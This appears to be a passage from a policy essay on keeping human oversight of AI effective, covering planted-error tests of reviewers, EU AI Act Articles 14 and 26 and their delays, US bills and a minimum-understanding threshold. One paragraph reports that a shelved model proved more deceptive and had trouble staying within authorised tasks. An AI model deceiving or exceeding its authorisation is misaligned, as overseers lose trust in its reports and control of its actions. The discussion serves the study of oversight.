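A large organisation could detect a decline quite quickly. Suppose reviewers who used to catch 80 per cent of planted errors now catch 70 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall at the usual level of statistical significance, the organisation needs about 290 planted errors before the decline and another 290 after it. If each reviewer sees one planted error a week, a team of 60 would get through 290 in five weeks, but a lone reviewer would need more than five years. A small firm would have to pool its results with others or accept that it will notice only a steep fall.

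It is less clear who would run these tests. Employers have the access to run them but may not want to know the results, because a bad result could make them liable for everything their staff approved. A regulator could require the tests. In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the European Commission to publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor high-risk systems already in use, including a voluntary template. The template could include the share of planted errors that overseers catch. However, the companies that sell AI systems do this monitoring, and they usually don't employ the people who oversee those systems.

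All these measures also require someone who knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it would be difficult or even impossible to establish what an unbiased person should have decided in many oversight decisions. Planted errors avoid part of this problem, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. But the independent experts who recheck the agency's decisions need the same skill as good caseworkers. If they learned the job with the same AI, they may miss the same errors as the caseworkers, and their figures would not show the decline.

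### Deciding to act

Events in 2026 show that a company can notice a fault in its AI and give up a planned release because of it. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

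This is good evidence against the idea that competition always overrides caution. But it was close to the easiest possible case, because no customer depended on GPT-6.1 Astra yet and OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after the news. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had already built into their work would be much harder. The tests also examined only the model, so they could not have shown whether OpenAI's staff, or anyone else, had become worse at judging AI.

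Governments have moved more slowly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major US proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

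The proposals show that some politicians have noticed a problem and are willing to consider strong measures. But most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would not start for 18 months. If AI agents keep improving at the pace METR measured, the tasks they can finish will be about 32 times as long by then, so the evaluators would start work on systems very different from the ones that prompted the law.

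International agreement is weaker still. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could help people notice sudden failures, but they would help much less in noticing a slow decline in reviewers' skill, which may never produce an incident serious enough to report.

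Kulveit and colleagues warn that even a firm decision to restore human oversight can move the burden somewhere else. Suppose a new law lets everyone refused a benefit appeal to a human tribunal. Claimants use AI to write their appeals, and appeals rise from 20,000 to 100,000 a year. The tribunal can't hire five times as many judges, so it starts using AI to summarise the files and suggest rulings. The benefits agency now has outside scrutiny, but the tribunal has come to rely on AI as the agency did.

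### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has already written human oversight into law. Article 14 of the AI Act says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider (usually the company that develops the system) must supply it in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able to:

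- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

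As written, the Act requires much more than a person's presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions made entirely by machines. On this reading, it mainly concerns whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 concerns whether a person was prepared and positioned to step in. By the Article 14 standard, someone who watches a system and can really intervene may provide better protection than someone who clicks "approve" on every decision.

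The Act is less clear about how much competence is enough. It sets no minimum catch rate, and neither article specifies how or how often to test overseers. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* explains that a threshold is hard to set because there is no objective answer to what counts as "safe enough", and because the effect of oversight depends on the combination of technology, person and setting. The two articles also don't mention time, so an agency could give a caseworker with excellent training and full authority 40 seconds per file and argue that this was compatible with "necessary support".

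Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. But it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not help much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about the risks of AI agents were, if anything, less careful. Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the law puts this duty on the wrong party, or at least not on every party it should. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer controls the reviewer's workload and incentives, which also contribute to the bias.

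The text also doesn't mention lost skill. While the EU was preparing the law, the European Parliament warned in an opinion that relying on AI could make people miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. Article 14 still addresses automation bias, but it doesn't require overseers to stay in practice. An agency could appoint a highly competent caseworker as overseer in 2028, have AI decide every claim for ten years, and never check whether that person could still do the job. Article 26 would arguably forbid this, since it requires competent overseers, but a regulator would have to discover the problem before it could act.

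The Act is more specific about systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, for example by recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

### When the rules apply

Article 14 does not yet apply to any system. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as education and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission published its first draft, which referred to automation bias, in April 2021, more than six and a half years before anyone will have to comply.

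The amendment attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities meant to enforce the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and most of the others are still in development. The EU therefore postponed its oversight rules because it lacked some of the people and tools needed to apply them. This shows how a shortage of expertise can delay efforts to restore oversight as well as weaken it in the first place, although the EU's shortage didn't come from deskilling, since it had never built that capacity.

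Not everyone wants stricter rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mainly bought itself time. A government that tried to add competence tests would also face this opposition.

Some systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Article 14 also doesn't cover most AI, because it applies only to high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that these make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market. The online shop's coding agent would probably not be one of them, even if it charged thousands of people twice.

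The amendment also weakened Article 4, a broader duty that had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Companies must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but the law explicitly exempts them from guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent, so the change mainly affects other staff.

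According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), if anything determines whether a human fallback is real before December 2027, it will be contracts. A hospital's contract could, for instance, make a supplier pay if staff could not override its system. New EU product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, will help some injured people by presuming a defect where a product is too technically complex for them to prove one. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but courts usually become involved only after somebody has noticed the harm and traced it to a product.

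### A minimum level of understanding

Lin and colleagues propose a minimum level of understanding for each role, the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", which could supply the standard that Article 14 lacks. To meet it, an overseer must be able to find errors in plausible-looking output, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when a case should go no further. Lin and colleagues argue that strength in one of these abilities can't make up for failure in another.

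For each role, an organisation would write down what the overseer must understand, how to test that understanding without AI, and what failure would look like. At the benefits agency, a caseworker might need to know how income, savings and household size affect a claim. The test could use ten files without AI summaries, some with contradictory evidence. A typical sign of failure would be that a caseworker notices something odd but can only ask the AI to explain it.

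This is much more specific than "necessary competence", and it would identify a person who was competent when appointed but no longer is. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox similarly calls for rules that require a demonstrated ability to override a system, along with structured practice without AI, like the practice pilots get.

The proposal still has gaps. Lin and colleagues give no numbers, so each organisation would have to choose its own passing score, and one short of reviewers would be tempted to set it low. They also say that doctors needn't be able to diagnose patients without AI, yet they want doctors to be able to list possible diagnoses unaided, which is a large part of diagnosis. The threshold may also be too high for some work. For example, an engineer with a trustworthy proof checker doesn't have to rebuild the reasoning in the proof.

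A test of understanding would also miss most relative decline. A caseworker could easily pass it every year while the number of files quadrupled. Planting errors in ordinary work would reveal this decline, because the caseworker would have to find them at the normal pace.

Lin and colleagues also expect organisations to game the rules. If managers reward speed, staff will answer prompts meant to make them think with a stock phrase each time, and the prompts will slow work down without improving oversight. They suggest using such prompts only for unusual or high-stakes cases, and counting time spent on careful review as good performance.

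Lin and colleagues say that if people can't meet the threshold, the organisation should redesign the system, narrow the human role, or give responsibility to a team that can handle it. They also argue that nobody should take the blame for a system they couldn't really control. That would be fairer to caseworkers, and it might make managers more careful, since the responsibility would pass to whoever designed the job.

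Each of these repairs is easier while an organisation still has capable people. The agency needs experienced caseworkers to write the test, mark it and train those who fail. If it first tests its staff in 2028, a fifth of them may fail, and the rest can teach them. If it waits until 2045 and almost everyone fails, it will have to find teachers elsewhere, when other agencies may be looking too.
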